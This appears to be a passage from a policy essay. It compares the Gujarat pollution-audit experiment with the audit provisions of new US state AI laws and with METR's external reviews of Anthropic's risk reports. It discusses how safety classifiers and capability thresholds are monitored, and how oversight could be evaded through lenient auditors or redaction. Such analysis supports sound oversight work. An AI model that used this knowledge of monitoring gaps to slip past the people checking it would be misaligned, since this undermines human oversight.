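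The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later.
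- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise measurements at factories under the old system, which showed how honestly those factories had been audited. The most striking readings were for particulates, an air pollutant.

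| Share of particulate readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings by the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed that a factory was within the law. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

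Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at factories in the new system. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, so the others had less reason to cut pollution after an honest report.

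The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new system got all of them. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, so that change probably helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a fixed fee achieves little if the factory can still choose a lenient auditor.

Repeat measurements would suit safety classifiers well. A testing body could send the same set of questions through ordinary accounts every month, without telling the developer which accounts it was using. If Anthropic's eleven-month gap affected ordinary accounts, such a test might have found it within weeks. The main difficulty is that classifiers have no standard unit of measurement, as pollution does, so their success rate depends on which questions the testers choose.

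### Audits under the new state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but the state dropped it after months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual audits from January 2028 for developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Technology companies also lobbied hard against this law, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

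The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles Gujarat's old system more than the new one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | the factory | random assignment | the developer |
| Who pays | the factory | a central fund | the developer |
| Can pay depend on the result? | it could in practice | only on accuracy | no |
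| Routine repeat checks | no | 20% of readings | none required |

Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bans payment for a particular audit result. But a developer that dislikes an audit can hire a different auditor the next year, and auditors will know this. The law's audit provisions also lack Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same client.

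AI auditors may have more of a reputation to lose than the small audit firms in Gujarat did, but reputation didn't fully protect credit ratings from conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

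Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. It already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law, so it could collect the auditors' pay the same way and assign auditors by lot from an approved list. The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to have the required independence and AI safety expertise.

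Even a fully independent auditor may never examine a classifier's threshold. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires the developer to follow its own framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and how it reduces the risk, but the law sets no minimum share of dangerous requests that a classifier must catch. If a framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor can confirm that a classifier exists and that someone is in charge of it, but has no standard for judging the threshold. British gambling rules have the same weakness, because each operator defines "strong indicators of harm" for itself. Cotra similarly argues that companies don't yet make standardised, verifiable claims that AI can't escape human control.

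The penalties are also small. Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that barely meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while French law allows the gambling regulator's sanctions commission to impose fines of up to 5%. The three state laws cover only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They usually wouldn't cover a classifier's failure to stop ordinary fraud.

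### METR's review of Anthropic

Some developers already admit outside reviewers voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for about eleven weeks and interviewed around 15 employees. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

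METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not how well its classifiers work, but this too involved a threshold that the company had set and measured itself. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of 2 in the public version, but was less certain in the private one, where its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

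METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A single figure of 1.97 against a line at 2 can't reveal a bias, though it may recall the Gujarat auditors' readings. METR's own estimate for October was about 2, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. That uncertainty is more important, because with a range that wide, an honest company and a self-serving one could both report being below the line. The result then depends on who decides the doubtful cases, and in August Anthropic decided them.

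METR receives no fee that it could lose by criticising Anthropic, and it has criticised the company before. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Still, Anthropic chose METR and can decide not to invite it back.

Anthropic has also had a say over what METR publishes. The October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covers another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not, and it removed nothing. For an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) wrote a draft that Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

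The November terms let Anthropic remove non-public information and let METR disclose the removals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, since faster rivals could add to the danger, but the cuts also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets. Readers can't tell how much each motive mattered and have to trust METR's judgment.

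A regulator could read such evidence in confidence, as France's regulator does with gambling records. Illinois's law doesn't clearly allow this. Developers must give the state a redacted copy of each audit report, but DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. The developer only has to keep that version for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward.
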